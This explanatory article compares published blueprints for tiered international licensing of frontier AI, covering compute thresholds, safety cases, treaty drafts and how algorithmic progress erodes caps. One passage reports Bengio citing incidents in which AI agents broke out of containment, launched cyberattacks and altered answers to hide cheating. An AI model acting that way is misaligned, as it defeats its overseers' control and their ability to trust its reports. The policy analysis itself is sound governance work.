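# Published blueprints for multi-tier international licensing of frontier AI

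## What is tiered international licensing of frontier AI?

Tiered international licensing is a proposed way of governing frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Developers in every participating country would need official permission to train or release certain systems, and the conditions would tighten in steps as the systems grew more powerful or more dangerous. Each tier is a class of AI systems or training runs that falls under the same rules. Most designs place few or no rules on ordinary systems, and either ban systems in the top tier or allow only a joint international laboratory to build them. Since 2023, researchers, think tanks and campaign groups have published blueprints for such schemes, ranging from essays to complete treaty texts.

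### What a licence adds

A licence is permission that someone must obtain before starting an activity, and that an authority can refuse or withdraw. For example, Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer but it contains the answers* describes how Parliament turned to licensing to deal with disorder in English pubs, and how the licences came with duties, including some responsibility for customers' behaviour.

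If a town licenses pubs, each pub stays shut until the council approves it, and must close again if the council withdraws the licence. Weaker tools let a pub open before any official has assessed it. Under registration, the landlord submits a name and address and can open the same evening. Under a reporting requirement, the landlord must tell the council about each brawl afterwards. Under voluntary certification, a trade body offers a certificate for a well-kept cellar, but the landlord doesn't need one to open. If the town relies on liability alone, a customer who falls through a rotten stair can sue for damages.

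*AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, a study by Guha, Lawrence and other lawyers and computer scientists, mostly at Stanford, defines licensing in much the same way. A licence permits what the law otherwise prohibits, typically after an official has reviewed the application at some length. The study describes registration as closer to a formality, but adds that the labels are unreliable. American pesticide makers "register" their products, yet the Environmental Protection Agency weighs costs and benefits before approving them, so the register works as a licence. A blueprint therefore proposes licensing if someone can refuse approval, whatever the drafters call the procedure. Licensing also has to be enforced. The study notes that almost 55 percent of the American clinical trials in one sample had broken federal reporting rules, despite possible fines of thousands of dollars a day.

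*Mapping AI Policy* (2026) counts licensing among the measures that prevent harm and incident reporting among those that respond to it. Liability partly does both, since the prospect of damages makes firms careful in advance. Curl and Rozenshtein argue that prevention is most valuable when harm can't be undone or arrives too fast for a remedy. But prevention requires officials to guess the harms beforehand, and because AI has so many uses, they may easily forbid too much.

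An analysis in the legal publication Lawfare explains that American tort law, the law of compensation for injuries, already applies to frontier developers. But the threat of a lawsuit is a weaker deterrent against very large disasters, because a company cannot pay for damage that exceeds its assets and insurance coverage. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* concedes this and proposes punitive damages. When an AI system causes modest harm that could easily have been catastrophic, the court would charge the company for the risk as well as the harm. This works only if someone recognises a near miss before a catastrophe happens.

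Smith (2024), in *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, describes separate licences for data centres, training and release. In Smith's example, Microsoft would need a licence for the data centres, and OpenAI would apply for a second to train a model there and a third to offer it to customers. Licensing only the release would leave some of the risk unaddressed, because thieves could copy a powerful model from a poorly secured data centre during training.

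### Counting computation

A licensing office has to know which projects need its permission before there is a system to test. Most drafters base this on the amount of arithmetic used in training. Developers train a model by running huge amounts of data through it and repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers, which takes a vast number of additions and multiplications. Each of these is a floating-point operation, or FLOP. Training compute is the total number of FLOP used to make a model. FLOP/s, or floating-point operations per second, measures the speed of a chip or data centre. People often confuse the two abbreviations, but FLOP differs from FLOP/s as kilometres differ from kilometres per hour.

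An example makes the relation plain. The H100, an AI chip from the American company Nvidia, performs roughly 10^15 operations a second at the numerical precision common in training. About 1,000 of them together run at 10^18 FLOP/s. To reach a training compute of 10^25 FLOP, the cluster needs

10^25 ÷ 10^18 = 10^7 seconds,

and since a day has 86,400 seconds, that is about 116 days of full use. Real clusters spend part of their time waiting for data. If this one averaged 40 percent of its top speed, the run would take 289 days. Ten thousand chips at full speed would finish in under twelve. The training compute is 10^25 FLOP every time. A limit on FLOP therefore restricts the model, whereas a limit on FLOP/s restricts the building that houses the chips, and with it how quickly anyone could train a forbidden model in secret. Some blueprints contain both.

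*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviewed the proposals published since 2023 and found that most of them rely on a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which a rule applies. One reason is that models trained with more compute tend to be more capable, a regularity researchers call scaling laws, and more capable models can do more harm. The other reason is practical, since compute is "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable", a phrase the review quotes from Girish Sastry and co-authors. Large data centres are hard to hide. Suppliers can refuse to deliver chips, and the supply chain is so concentrated that a refusal is hard to get around. Inspectors can calculate the compute used by multiplying the number of chips by their speed and the length of the training run, which is easier than judging how capable a model is.

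Compute still does not measure danger. Scaling laws are observed patterns, and better algorithms keep reducing the computation needed for a given ability, so any fixed threshold becomes outdated. Guha and colleagues add that developers can improve a model considerably after training by tuning it further or connecting it to other software, so a model that was initially below the threshold may later belong above it. Experts also disagree about which computation to count. Some would include only the first long phase of training, while others would add later refinement and the computation used to serve users.

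But the alternatives also have problems. The number of parameters in a model tracks training compute but is harder to monitor, there is no standard measure of the quality of training data, and nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before it exists. Scholefield and colleagues report that compute thresholds therefore serve only as a first filter, to pick out the projects worth a closer look.

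### The safety case

For a closer review, many drafters want the developer to submit a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system's risk stays below a stated level. The practice comes from industries such as nuclear power and offshore oil.

A safety case starts from a claim, for instance that releasing a certain model will not raise the chance of a biological attack above an agreed figure. The developer then divides the claim into parts that evidence can support. For example, the developer might argue that the model lacks the relevant knowledge, or that it has the knowledge but its safeguards stop it from helping, and thieves cannot copy the model and remove the safeguards. The developer supports each part with evidence such as test results, records of experts' attempts to break the safeguards, and security audits. The regulator looks for the weakest part, because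 if one part fails, so does the conclusion, however good the remaining evidence is.

The most important feature of a safety case is that it puts the burden of proof on the developer, so a developer whose evidence is inconclusive does not get the licence. Scholefield and colleagues describe a disagreement about this burden. Luca Righetti, who studies tests of AI systems, assumes that officials will have to show that a model is dangerous before they can stop it. He therefore recommends tests dramatic enough to persuade them, such as a controlled trial of whether amateurs with AI help could make a bioweapon. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, who have drafted treaty proposals, want developers to supply positive evidence of safety.

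Evidence about a system's safety is, for now, usually inconclusive. Small changes in a test's wording can change the result markedly, and no list of tests covers every way a system might do damage. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, has said that such evaluations cannot yet certify a system as safe. Righetti argues that failures in these tests are more informative than successes. A model that cannot perform a dangerous task in a test is probably safe in that respect, but one that can answer hard questions about biology may still be of little use to a would-be poisoner. Strictly requiring a safety case could therefore amount to a ban on the most capable systems until the science of testing improves.

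### Why tiers, and why across borders

The main argument for tiers is that regulators have limited attention. Guha and colleagues noted in 2023 that Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, held more than 120,000 of them. No office could examine that many carefully, and one that tried would likely miss the few that mattered. Regulators of other products have long faced this problem. The US Food and Drug Administration, for example, sorts medical devices into risk classes. Makers of the least risky devices face only general controls, while riskier devices may need approval before sale and a factory inspection. Makers in every class must report deaths and serious injuries.

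Tiers also reduce the advantage that licensing gives large companies, which can afford lawyers and auditors when small ones often cannot. Heavy rules for everybody would tend to leave the field to the firms that already lead it, while lighter rules in the lower tiers spare small developers that burden. But every boundary gives companies a reason to stay just below it. When the United States restricted exports of fast chips to China, Nvidia designed a slower one that fell under the limit. Guha and colleagues observe that regulators have to decide whether this counts as evasion or as the rule working as intended.

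Scholefield and colleagues find three arguments in the literature for making licensing international. First, harm from AI does not stay in the country where the developer is based. Second, checking compliance probably takes several governments, because the chips pass through several countries on their way to a data centre. Third, competing states may neglect safety for fear of falling behind, and a shared rule could ease that fear. Beyond these arguments, a developer that fails to get a licence in one country can move, or rent computers in another. A national licence may still do some good at home, but it cannot achieve the drafters' aim of keeping certain systems from existing anywhere until somebody can show that they are safe.

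### The premise, and those who reject it

That aim is based on the premise that some future AI systems could cause a catastrophe or escape human control. Experts disagree about how likely this is and how soon it might happen. Some think the outcome could be "the marginalization or extinction of humanity", according to the *International AI Safety Report* of 2025.

Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chaired that report, presented the premise to the United Nations Security Council in September 2026. *Yoshua Bengio urges UN Security Council to license frontier AI* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he cited incidents from the preceding summer in which AI agents broke out of their containment, launched coordinated cyberattacks and altered answers to conceal cheating. Those incidents make loss of control hard to dismiss as fantasy, but they do not show whether it could grow into an irreversible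 catastrophe.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think the premise is wrong. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) they argue that AI will change society over decades, as electricity did, with people remaining in control of it, and that governments should build up society's resilience instead of restricting who may develop the technology. Guha and colleagues are sceptical on narrower grounds. They compare the alarm about AI and bioweapons to the alarm about synthetic biology in 2010, which faded when the predicted disasters did not happen, and they found on Wikipedia much the same pointers that a chatbot had given to students. The Wikipedia comparison concerned the models of 2023 and is weak evidence about those of 2026. But they are still right to ask how much a model adds to what a malicious person could find without it.

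Other critics do not dispute the premise, but would regulate what people do with AI and leave developers free to experiment without licences. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, replies that rules on uses can be as burdensome as rules on models, and often more so.

### Where things stand

Bengio asked the Security Council for something that does not yet exist. No international licensing scheme for AI is in force as of December 2026. The first binding treaty on AI, the Council of Europe's Framework Convention, opened for signature in 2024 and needs five ratifications to take effect (Wahl, *Anniversary of CoE's AI Convention*). It covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and creates no licences. The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to open a channel for talks on AI safety (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026), but in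 November President Trump publicly opposed global regulation of AI (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026).

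## Which blueprints exist, and how many tiers does each have?

At least twelve blueprints appeared between May 2023 and November 2025. They have two to five tiers, most commonly three. Three of the twelve include treaty text. The others are essays, reports, policy briefs and web pages.

Drafters count tiers in different ways, so a comparison needs a single rule. The simplest is to count every class of AI systems or training runs that is treated differently, including the unregulated class at the bottom and the prohibited class at the top. A blueprint with one boundary therefore has two tiers. Kinds of licence, stages in a timetable and exemptions for single projects do not count as tiers.

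### 2023: from one boundary to two

The earliest of the twelve is *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), a short post by three leaders of OpenAI, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever. It discusses superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly all cognitive tasks. They suggest an authority modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, to inspect and audit any project above some threshold of capability or computing resources. Companies and open-source projects below the threshold would need no licences or audits. The blueprint therefore has two tiers, but the post gives no figure for the boundary. Unlike most later drafters, the three wanted superintelligence to arrive. They thought that stopping it would take something like a global surveillance regime, and that even this might fail.

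*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, August 2023) describes an international system in far more detail. Its twelve authors are mostly academics, and two worked at Microsoft. They wanted to bring every country's rules up to a common minimum, starting with civilian AI because they expected military arms control to take longer. Their proposed International AI Organization would certify countries, and certified countries would refuse imports that contain AI from uncertified ones. Certification could, for example, require a country to license models above a compute threshold. This again gives two tiers, models that need a license and models that don't, and neither is banned. Certification doesn't add a tier because it applies to countries rather than AI systems.

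The drafts of that autumn were more restrictive. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposed a single, highly secure international facility as the only place where anyone could develop advanced AI. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that matches people at most intellectual tasks.) A global moratorium would stop all other training runs above a set amount of compute. Such a facility is a joint laboratory, and the systems that only it may build form a reserved tier. The main text therefore has two tiers, one free and one reserved. A footnote suggests a third tier between them, in which national authorities would monitor and audit training runs above a lower threshold. The paper calls MAGIC a positive vision of the future and leaves aside whether governments would accept the moratorium.

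Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil then made the middle tier part of the main proposal in a policy paper for Britain's AI safety summit in November 2023. The current version, Miotti's *Taking control* (2025), describes "a tiered approach" with two thresholds. Development below a "danger threshold" stays as it is. Above that threshold, a developer must give a regulator evidence that the system is safe, and above a higher "moratorium threshold" only MAGIC may proceed. The paper was meant as an alternative to the voluntary policies under which AI companies test their own models and promise to respond to dangerous results. Miotti objects that these policies let a company decide how much risk is acceptable and drop its promises if it believes a competitor is behaving recklessly. Under the paper's timetable, most of the major AI powers would sign a treaty within twelve months of the summit, but no such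 treaty followed.

The Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation (TAISC), by Tolga Bilge, is one of two 2023 drafts written as treaties. According to Scholefield and colleagues, it sets one compute threshold above which only a Joint AI Safety Laboratory may develop models, and a much higher one above which nobody may. On that account, TAISC has three tiers: free, reserved for the laboratory, and banned. The laboratory would also study how to make advanced AI safe.

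The other is the text in Miotti (2023), *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, which borrows from the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, the Chemical Weapons Convention and TAISC. A compute cap is a compute threshold above which training or operation is forbidden. Article II uses the same two thresholds as *Taking control*, so the treaty has three tiers, although its title suggests one threshold and two tiers. It also bans human-level AI and superintelligence, however little compute they need. Wasil, who worked on the draft, introduced it in a forum post of the same title (2023) and asked for follow-up work to strengthen it and describe the limits in more detail.

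### 2024 and 2025: new ways of sorting

The campaign group PauseAI wants a treaty that all members of the United Nations would sign. Scholefield and colleagues cite a 2024 version of its proposal. An agency similar to the IAEA would have to approve training runs above a certain size. Developers could train general systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's best model of 2023, only if they could guarantee safety. Counting the models too small to need approval, the proposal has three tiers. The upper boundary is out of date, because every frontier model of 2026 is more powerful than GPT-4 and would belong in the strictest tier.

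Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues (2024), in *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, replaced compute with a judgement about risk. The authors worked at the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, and had a broader purpose than most drafters. They wanted countries to share the benefits of AI and make joint decisions about its future, as well as to reduce its dangers. Under a framework convention, countries first agree on aims and procedures, then negotiate separate protocols on particular subjects. The tiers belong to a proposed protocol on public safety, so a country could sign the convention without accepting them. (The Council of Europe's Framework Convention is a different agreement.)

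The CIGI convention has four tiers. Systems with negligible risk need no common rules, and those with manageable risk need a licence. Only a joint laboratory may develop systems with tolerable risk, and nobody may develop those with unacceptable risk until better safeguards exist. Cass-Beggs and colleagues offer these tiers as an illustration and call their recommendations preliminary.

*A Narrow Path*, published by Miotti, Bilge, Dave Kasten and James Newport in October 2024, is the main plan of the campaign group ControlAI. It has three consecutive phases, which are not licensing tiers. Countries would first pass laws to prevent anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years, then create international institutions to keep those laws from collapsing under rivalry between states, and finally develop the science needed to build powerful AI under human control. A separate ControlAI brief,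 *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, gives the details of licensing. The brief has three tiers by the common rule, but they differ from the three that ControlAI lists.

The Aguirre–FLI scheme has the most tiers, with five. It was published in February 2025 in *Safety Standards Delivering Controllable and Beneficial AI Tools*, by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, and in March in an essay by the institute's director, Anthony Aguirre. It aims to steer companies away from AGI that would replace people and towards tools that people can control. The institute cites two models for the tiers, the five-part American classification of drugs and the safety levels that the AI company Anthropic uses internally. The lower four tiers depend on how many of three properties (autonomy, generality and intelligence) a system has to a high degree,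 while the top tier depends on compute alone.

Scholefield and colleagues returned to a single boundary, a compute threshold, in the Conditional AI Safety Treaty, which they proposed in March 2025 at the end of a review of earlier proposals. Two of the three authors belong to the Existential Risk Observatory, which had first proposed the treaty in *Time* magazine in 2024 (Barten, 2025, *New AI safety treaty paper out*). A network of national AI safety institutes would audit developers above the threshold and could pause a project whose risks were unacceptable. The authors wanted measures that governments could introduce immediately and adapt as research advanced. The treaty has two tiers, below and above the threshold. The pause does not add a third, because it is decided for each project after an audit, not by a boundary set in advance.

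The governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wrote the MIRI agreement of November 2025 to postpone superintelligence until it can be developed safely, possibly for decades. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) envisages a coalition led by the United States and China. It has three tiers: small training runs would remain unrestricted, larger ones would need approval and monitoring, and the largest would be illegal. The agreement would also ban research that advances towards superintelligence or would make the agreement harder to verify, however little compute that research uses. An appendix contains the full treaty text with commentary. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

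A closely related text, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, appears on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The drafters say that they are not policymakers and offer the text as an illustration. The draft has the same three tiers, but *Article IV* lets the treaty's Executive Council make exceptions by a two-thirds vote, for instance for medical technology or self-driving vehicles. Some of those exceptions could allow training runs above the upper boundary.

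| Blueprint | Date | Tiers | What the tiers sort by | Treaty text? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, post on superintelligence | May 2023 | 2 | Capability or compute | No |
| Trager and colleagues, certification of countries | August 2023 | 2 | Compute | No |
| Hausenloy and colleagues, MAGIC | October 2023 | 2, or 3 with the footnote | Compute | No |
| Miotti, *Taking control* | October 2023, revised 2025 | 3 | Compute | No |
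| TAISC | 2023 | 3 | Compute | Yes |
| Miotti, compute-cap treaty | November 2023 | 3 | Compute, plus capability for the ban | Yes |
| PauseAI, proposal | 2024 version | 3 | Model size, compute and capability | No |
| Cass-Beggs and colleagues, CIGI convention | 2024 | 4 | Judged risk | No |
| ControlAI, ControlAI plan | October 2024 (*A Narrow Path*) | 3 | Compute, plus capability for the ban | No |
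| Future of Life Institute, Aguirre–FLI scheme | February 2025 | 5 | Capability, plus compute for the top tier | No |
| Scholefield and colleagues, Conditional treaty | March 2025 | 2 | Compute | No |
| Scher and colleagues, MIRI agreement | November 2025 | 3 | Compute | Yes |

### Three licences are not three tiers

ControlAI describes its licensing system as "three-tiered", with a training licence for developers of large models, a compute licence for large data centres and cloud providers, and an application licence for firms that build products on a licensed model. The tiers cover different activities rather than different levels of danger.

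Suppose a company trains a large model in its own data centre and then builds a medical assistant on top of it. The company needs a compute licence for the data centre, a training licence for the model and an application licence for the assistant. In a tiered system, the model would belong to exactly one class, whose rules would determine what the company had to do. If the same project can fall into several classes at once, the classes are probably kinds of licence rather than tiers.

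ControlAI's brief in effect has three tiers. Models below the training threshold need no training licence, models above it need one, and certain systems are banned altogether, including any that surpass human intelligence in general tasks and any that can improve other AI systems. The ban also applies to models too small to need a licence, so a small model that gained a forbidden ability would move directly from the lowest tier to the highest. This cannot happen in a scheme that sorts models by compute alone.

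Trager and colleagues also describe licences for frontier models, for the firms that train them and for large data centres, but they call these three forms of licensing rather than tiers. A firm's licence would depend partly on whether it could document that it had followed the rules in the past, so a regulator could turn away a careless firm even if its next model was no more dangerous than a competitor's. Tiers don't allow for this, because they classify the system regardless of who is building it.

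### What the number of tiers leaves out

The number of tiers doesn't show whether the top tier is banned outright or reserved for a joint laboratory. A treaty with a single compute cap has two tiers, because training is unrestricted below the cap and forbidden above it. If the treaty exempts a joint laboratory, there are still two tiers, but the upper one is reserved rather than banned. A third tier appears only if the laboratory has its own limit, as in TAISC. *Taking control* and the compute-cap treaty have the same number of tiers and the same boundaries, but *Taking control* lets MAGIC work above the upper boundary, while the treaty makes no exception for a laboratory.

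The number of tiers in practice also depends on who is developing the system. For a private company, the CIGI convention has three, because the company may not build systems of either tolerable or unacceptable risk, and the boundary between those two tiers affects only the joint laboratory. TAISC and the MIRI agreement each have three tiers on paper. On Scholefield and colleagues' account, TAISC leaves a company with two, since it may train a model freely or not at all. Under the MIRI agreement, a company could still apply for approval in the middle tier.

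The Aguirre–FLI scheme has five tiers for release but only four for training. A system that is strong in one of the three properties must pass a safety audit before release, while a system weak in all three needs no audit. Neither faces any requirement during training, so they count as one tier at that stage.

The blueprints also number their tiers differently, which makes them harder to compare. The Aguirre–FLI (Future of Life Institute) scheme starts at zero, so its Risk Tier 4 is the fifth tier, while the CIGI convention by Cass-Beggs and colleagues starts at one. A company could build a Risk Tier 3 system under the Aguirre–FLI scheme if it met very demanding conditions, but tier three of the CIGI convention is closed to companies.

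A blueprint with more tiers is not necessarily stricter. MAGIC has two tiers in its main text and would bar every company in the world from advanced AI development. The Aguirre–FLI scheme has five tiers and would permit even AGI below the compute cap if the developer could prove mathematically that people could control it.

The popularity of three tiers is also weaker evidence of agreement because several of the blueprints share authors. Miotti wrote or co-wrote four of the twelve blueprints and Bilge two, including one they wrote together. Six blueprints have three tiers in their main proposal, and Miotti or Bilge worked on all of them except PauseAI's and MIRI's.

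## Where do the compute thresholds fall?

The numerical thresholds in the blueprints range from 10^21 to 10^27 FLOP. The lowest is where regulation starts in Miotti's compute-cap treaty, which sets its ban at 10^24. The highest is where the ban starts in Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*, the March 2025 essay that sets out the Aguirre–FLI scheme. Its ban threshold is a thousand times higher than Miotti's.

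The table gives the figures in nine of the blueprints. Those for TAISC, Trager and colleagues, PauseAI, ControlAI and Aguirre come from secondary accounts, so the blueprints themselves may attach conditions that the table doesn't show.

| Blueprint | Oversight starts at (FLOP) | Only a joint laboratory above (FLOP) | Forbidden above (FLOP) | Limit on speed (FLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trager and colleagues, 2023 | 10^24 | – | – | – |
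| Hausenloy and colleagues, MAGIC, 2023 | No figure | 10^24 | – | – |
| Miotti, compute-cap treaty, 2023 | 10^21 | – | 10^24 | – |
| TAISC, 2023 | – | 10^23 | 2.5×10^25 | – |
| PauseAI, 2024 version | No figure | – | 10^25, unless safety is guaranteed | – |
| ControlAI plan, 2024 | 10^25 | – | By capability, no figure | 10^17 per data centre, above which it needs a licence |
| Aguirre, Aguirre–FLI scheme, 2025 | 10^25 (reporting) | – | 10^27 | 10^20 for running a system, above which it is forbidden |
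| Miotti, *Taking control*, 2025 revision | No figure | 10^24 | – | – |
| Scher and colleagues, MIRI agreement, 2025 | 10^22 | – | 10^24, or 10^23 for further training of older models | 1.6×10^16 per cluster, above which inspectors monitor it |

One H100 chip running at 40 percent of its top speed performs 10^21 FLOP in about 29 days. Reaching 10^24 FLOP in the same time takes a thousand chips, and 10^27 takes a million. A university group could therefore cross the first threshold in Miotti's treaty with a single chip, while only a few very large companies could get near Aguirre's cap.

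A data centre just under ControlAI's limit on computing speed would need more than three years at full speed to reach 10^25 FLOP. Scher and colleagues calculate that a cluster at their own limit, equal to 16 H100s, would reach 10^22 FLOP in 7.3 days and 10^24 in two years if it ran 8-bit arithmetic at half its top speed. They accept that somebody with undeclared chips could train a model in the monitored tier, but count on the two-year training time to make the forbidden tier impractical.

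### Why the caps are so far apart

Nobody knows how much training compute it takes to make a dangerous model, so Scher and colleagues set a cap slightly below the compute used for the best models of August 2025. For comparison, DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3×10^24 FLOP. They chose a low cap because, in their view, setting it too high could lead to human extinction, while setting it too low would mean losing some useful AI. They also wanted a margin for better algorithms. They leave training below 10^22 FLOP alone because models of that size have so far seemed harmless and hobbyists would not cross the line by accident.

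The proposed cap would forbid new models as large as some that companies had already built. As a precedent, the proposal cites the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited the size of warships so tightly that the United States and other naval powers had to scrap dozens of them.

In *Taking control*, Miotti defends the same 10^24 threshold on different grounds, describing it as roughly the size of ChatGPT. The paper cites GPT-4's score at the 90th percentile on the American bar exam, some leading developers' expectation of AGI within a few years, and the far lower compute needs of the vast majority of AI projects. These are reasons for a low cap, but they don't favour 10^24 over 10^23 or 10^25. Hausenloy and colleagues, Miotti among them, had suggested 10^24 in October 2023 "given current levels of compute usage", and Miotti's September 2025 revision of *Taking control* still used that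 figure. The revised paper also swaps the risks of setting the threshold too low and too high. It warns that AGI could emerge outside the joint laboratory if the threshold is too low, and that safe work would be delayed if it is too high.

A cap of 10^24 FLOP would rule out many of the general-purpose tools that the Aguirre–FLI scheme is meant to encourage. The scheme can set a higher cap because its lower tiers already restrict dangerous systems, but it then depends on regulators' ability to judge a system's properties and its safety case. Regulators would have a much simpler task under a cap of 10^24 FLOP, since they would need only an honest count of operations.

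TAISC sets the strictest limit on private companies, reserving everything above 10^23 FLOP for its laboratory. This limit is one ten-thousandth of Aguirre's cap.

*A Narrow Path*, ControlAI's plan, requires a training licence starting at 10^25 FLOP. This is surprisingly high, since Miotti co-wrote the plan and Miotti's treaty bans training altogether at a tenth of that level. A model trained with 5×10^24 FLOP would be illegal under the treaty but would need no training licence under ControlAI's plan, unless it had a forbidden ability.

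### What counts towards the total

A threshold in FLOP needs a clear rule for counting operations. Writing one is difficult partly because operations have no standard size. Chips can store each number in 32 bits, 16, 8 or fewer, and they work faster with shorter numbers. A developer who switches from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic might therefore argue that each operation should count half as much.

Under the MIRI agreement, developers can't avoid the cap by using lower-precision arithmetic. Scher and colleagues count either the actual number of operations or the 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher. A run of 2×10^24 operations in 8-bit arithmetic therefore breaks the cap, even though its 16-bit equivalent might be only 10^24. Their definition of training covers both the first long phase and later refinement. It includes reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and the developer's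 software rewards good results, and large searches for the best settings if these update the model.

A harder problem is distillation, in which a developer trains a small model to imitate a large one. The small model can acquire much of the large one's ability with a fraction of the computation. Suppose a company uses 2×10^27 FLOP to train a large model, then 5×10^24 FLOP to train a small one on the large model's answers. If each model counts separately, the small one uses 1/200 of the compute allowed by a cap of 10^27 FLOP, although it could not exist without a training run that exceeded the cap.

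Under Aguirre's accounting rule, a distilled model's compute total includes its parent's training compute. The small model's total is then 2.005×10^27 FLOP, so it is illegal, like its parent. A developer couldn't get under the cap by distilling a forbidden model, even over several generations, because the total can only grow.

The rule is much harder to verify than an ordinary compute count, because counting chips and hours doesn't reveal where the training data came from. A company could buy millions of answers from a competitor's chatbot and describe them as the work of human writers. On a strict reading, almost any new language model would also inherit something from every large chatbot, because text from the web now includes a great deal of AI output. A workable version would need a minimum, such as a share of the training data below which a model inherits nothing.

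The MIRI agreement deals with the same loophole less directly. Its definition of a training run covers only computation that adjusts the model's own parameters, which seems to leave out the computation used to train the parent model. But above 10^22 FLOP, the developer must give inspectors all the training data and may use only techniques on an approved list. The authority could keep distillation from larger models off that list.

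### When is a running system too fast?

Aguirre also proposes a cap of 10^20 FLOP/s on how fast a system can run, to stop AI from "operating too quickly" as well as from becoming too powerful. That is about the speed of 100,000 H100s running at full capacity. Whether the cap is a strict limit depends on what counts as one system.

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each token takes about two floating-point operations (FLOP) for every parameter in use. A model that uses 500 billion parameters therefore needs about 10^12 FLOP per token. Writing 100 tokens a second for one user takes about 10^14 FLOP/s, so the cap would allow roughly a million such conversations at once.

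If the cap applies to each conversation, it is a million times higher than this model needs and restricts nothing. If it applies to the company's whole service, it limits how many customers the company may have, and a harmless but popular assistant could exceed it. Aguirre's aim fits a case between these, such as a company setting 10,000 copies to work on a single research project, with each copy passing results to the others. Together the copies could work far faster than any group of people, so it would make sense to add up their computation. Counting only copies that work on a common task would separate this case from a million unrelated chats, but the regulator would then have to know what the copies are doing as well as how many chips are in the building.

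### How a fixed line loosens

How long a fixed cap keeps a capability out of reach while algorithms improve follows from a short formula. If it needs C FLOP today, the cap is L, and the necessary computation shrinks by a factor of g each year, it will fit under the cap after

years = log(C ÷ L) ÷ log(g).

Estimates of g differ. Scher and colleagues use a factor of three, from a 2024 study by Anson Ho and others. Ho and other colleagues estimated about six in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025). At a factor of six, a capability that needs 10^27 FLOP today fits under a cap of 10^24 FLOP after log(1,000) ÷ log(6), or about 3.9 years.

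| Compute needed today, relative to the cap | Years until it fits, at threefold gains a year | Years until it fits, at sixfold gains a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 2.1 | 1.3 |
| 100 times | 4.2 | 2.6 |
| 1,000 times | 6.3 | 3.9 |

These times assume steady progress, which is not guaranteed. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone reduced the necessary computation about sevenfold, equivalent to around two years of progress.

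Something similar may have happened in 2026. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) examines OpenAI's figures for 13 of its models. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text after the first phase of training, so lower is better. OpenAI measured it on a fixed sample from its own code, and since February 2026 it has been falling about seven times faster than in the preceding years. This is a reason not to rely on the slower rate in the table. It doesn't mean that g is now seven times higher, because larger training runs also reduce loss, and the data do not separate their effect from that of better algorithms.

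Low caps might also last longer than the formula suggests. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many improvements help small training runs much less than large ones. In Davidson's invented example, one technique makes a run of 10^20 FLOP 1.1 times as efficient and a run of 10^25 FLOP four times as efficient. If developers measure their gains on their largest models, a rate of six may be too high for a run of 10^24 FLOP.

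Algorithmic progress also erodes the hardware limits. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a single H100 could do the work of MIRI's 16-chip cluster after two and a half years. At six times a year, it would take about a year and a half. Scher and colleagues conclude that if the trend continued, ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous and monitoring data centres would no longer be enough. The MIRI agreement therefore restricts research on algorithms as well as the size of training runs. Many readers will find the research restrictions the hardest part of the agreement to accept, but without them the cap would eventually stop working.

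### Who may move the line

All the drafters who discuss erosion want a way to change the thresholds. Miotti's treaty provides for a yearly review in Geneva and lets an international agency adjust both thresholds. In *Taking control*, Miotti has the joint laboratory, MAGIC, set and update the upper threshold, and signatories would discuss changes at least once a year. This would give the laboratory a conflict of interest, because every reduction would enlarge its own monopoly.

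Hausenloy and colleagues expect MAGIC to keep lowering its compute threshold as algorithms improve. They concede that such a threshold could become unworkable once advanced models are small and cheap to build.

The MIRI agreement has the most detailed procedure for changing thresholds. Its technical body proposes changes, and the head of that body can put one into force immediately if waiting would be a security risk. Such a change lapses after thirty days unless the Executive Council approves it. The council would initially consist of the United States and China, each with a veto. Scher and colleagues hope to inform these decisions by testing models trained with between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP to learn how capable a given amount of compute now makes a model.

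The veto matters because, if the two governments disagree, the threshold stays the same and the cap gets looser in practice. A drafter who wanted the opposite default could have the threshold fall automatically each year unless the council voted to keep it.

Even if the council agreed on every reduction, the cap would eventually become hard to enforce. To offset sixfold annual gains, the council would have to lower the cap from 10^24 FLOP to 1.7×10^23 after one year and 2.8×10^22 after two. After about 2.6 years the ban would start at 10^22, where monitoring starts today, and after 3.9 years at 10^21, which one chip can reach in a month. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services can probably locate data centres with around 10,000 H100s. They are unsure about those with 1,000, and expect those with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find.

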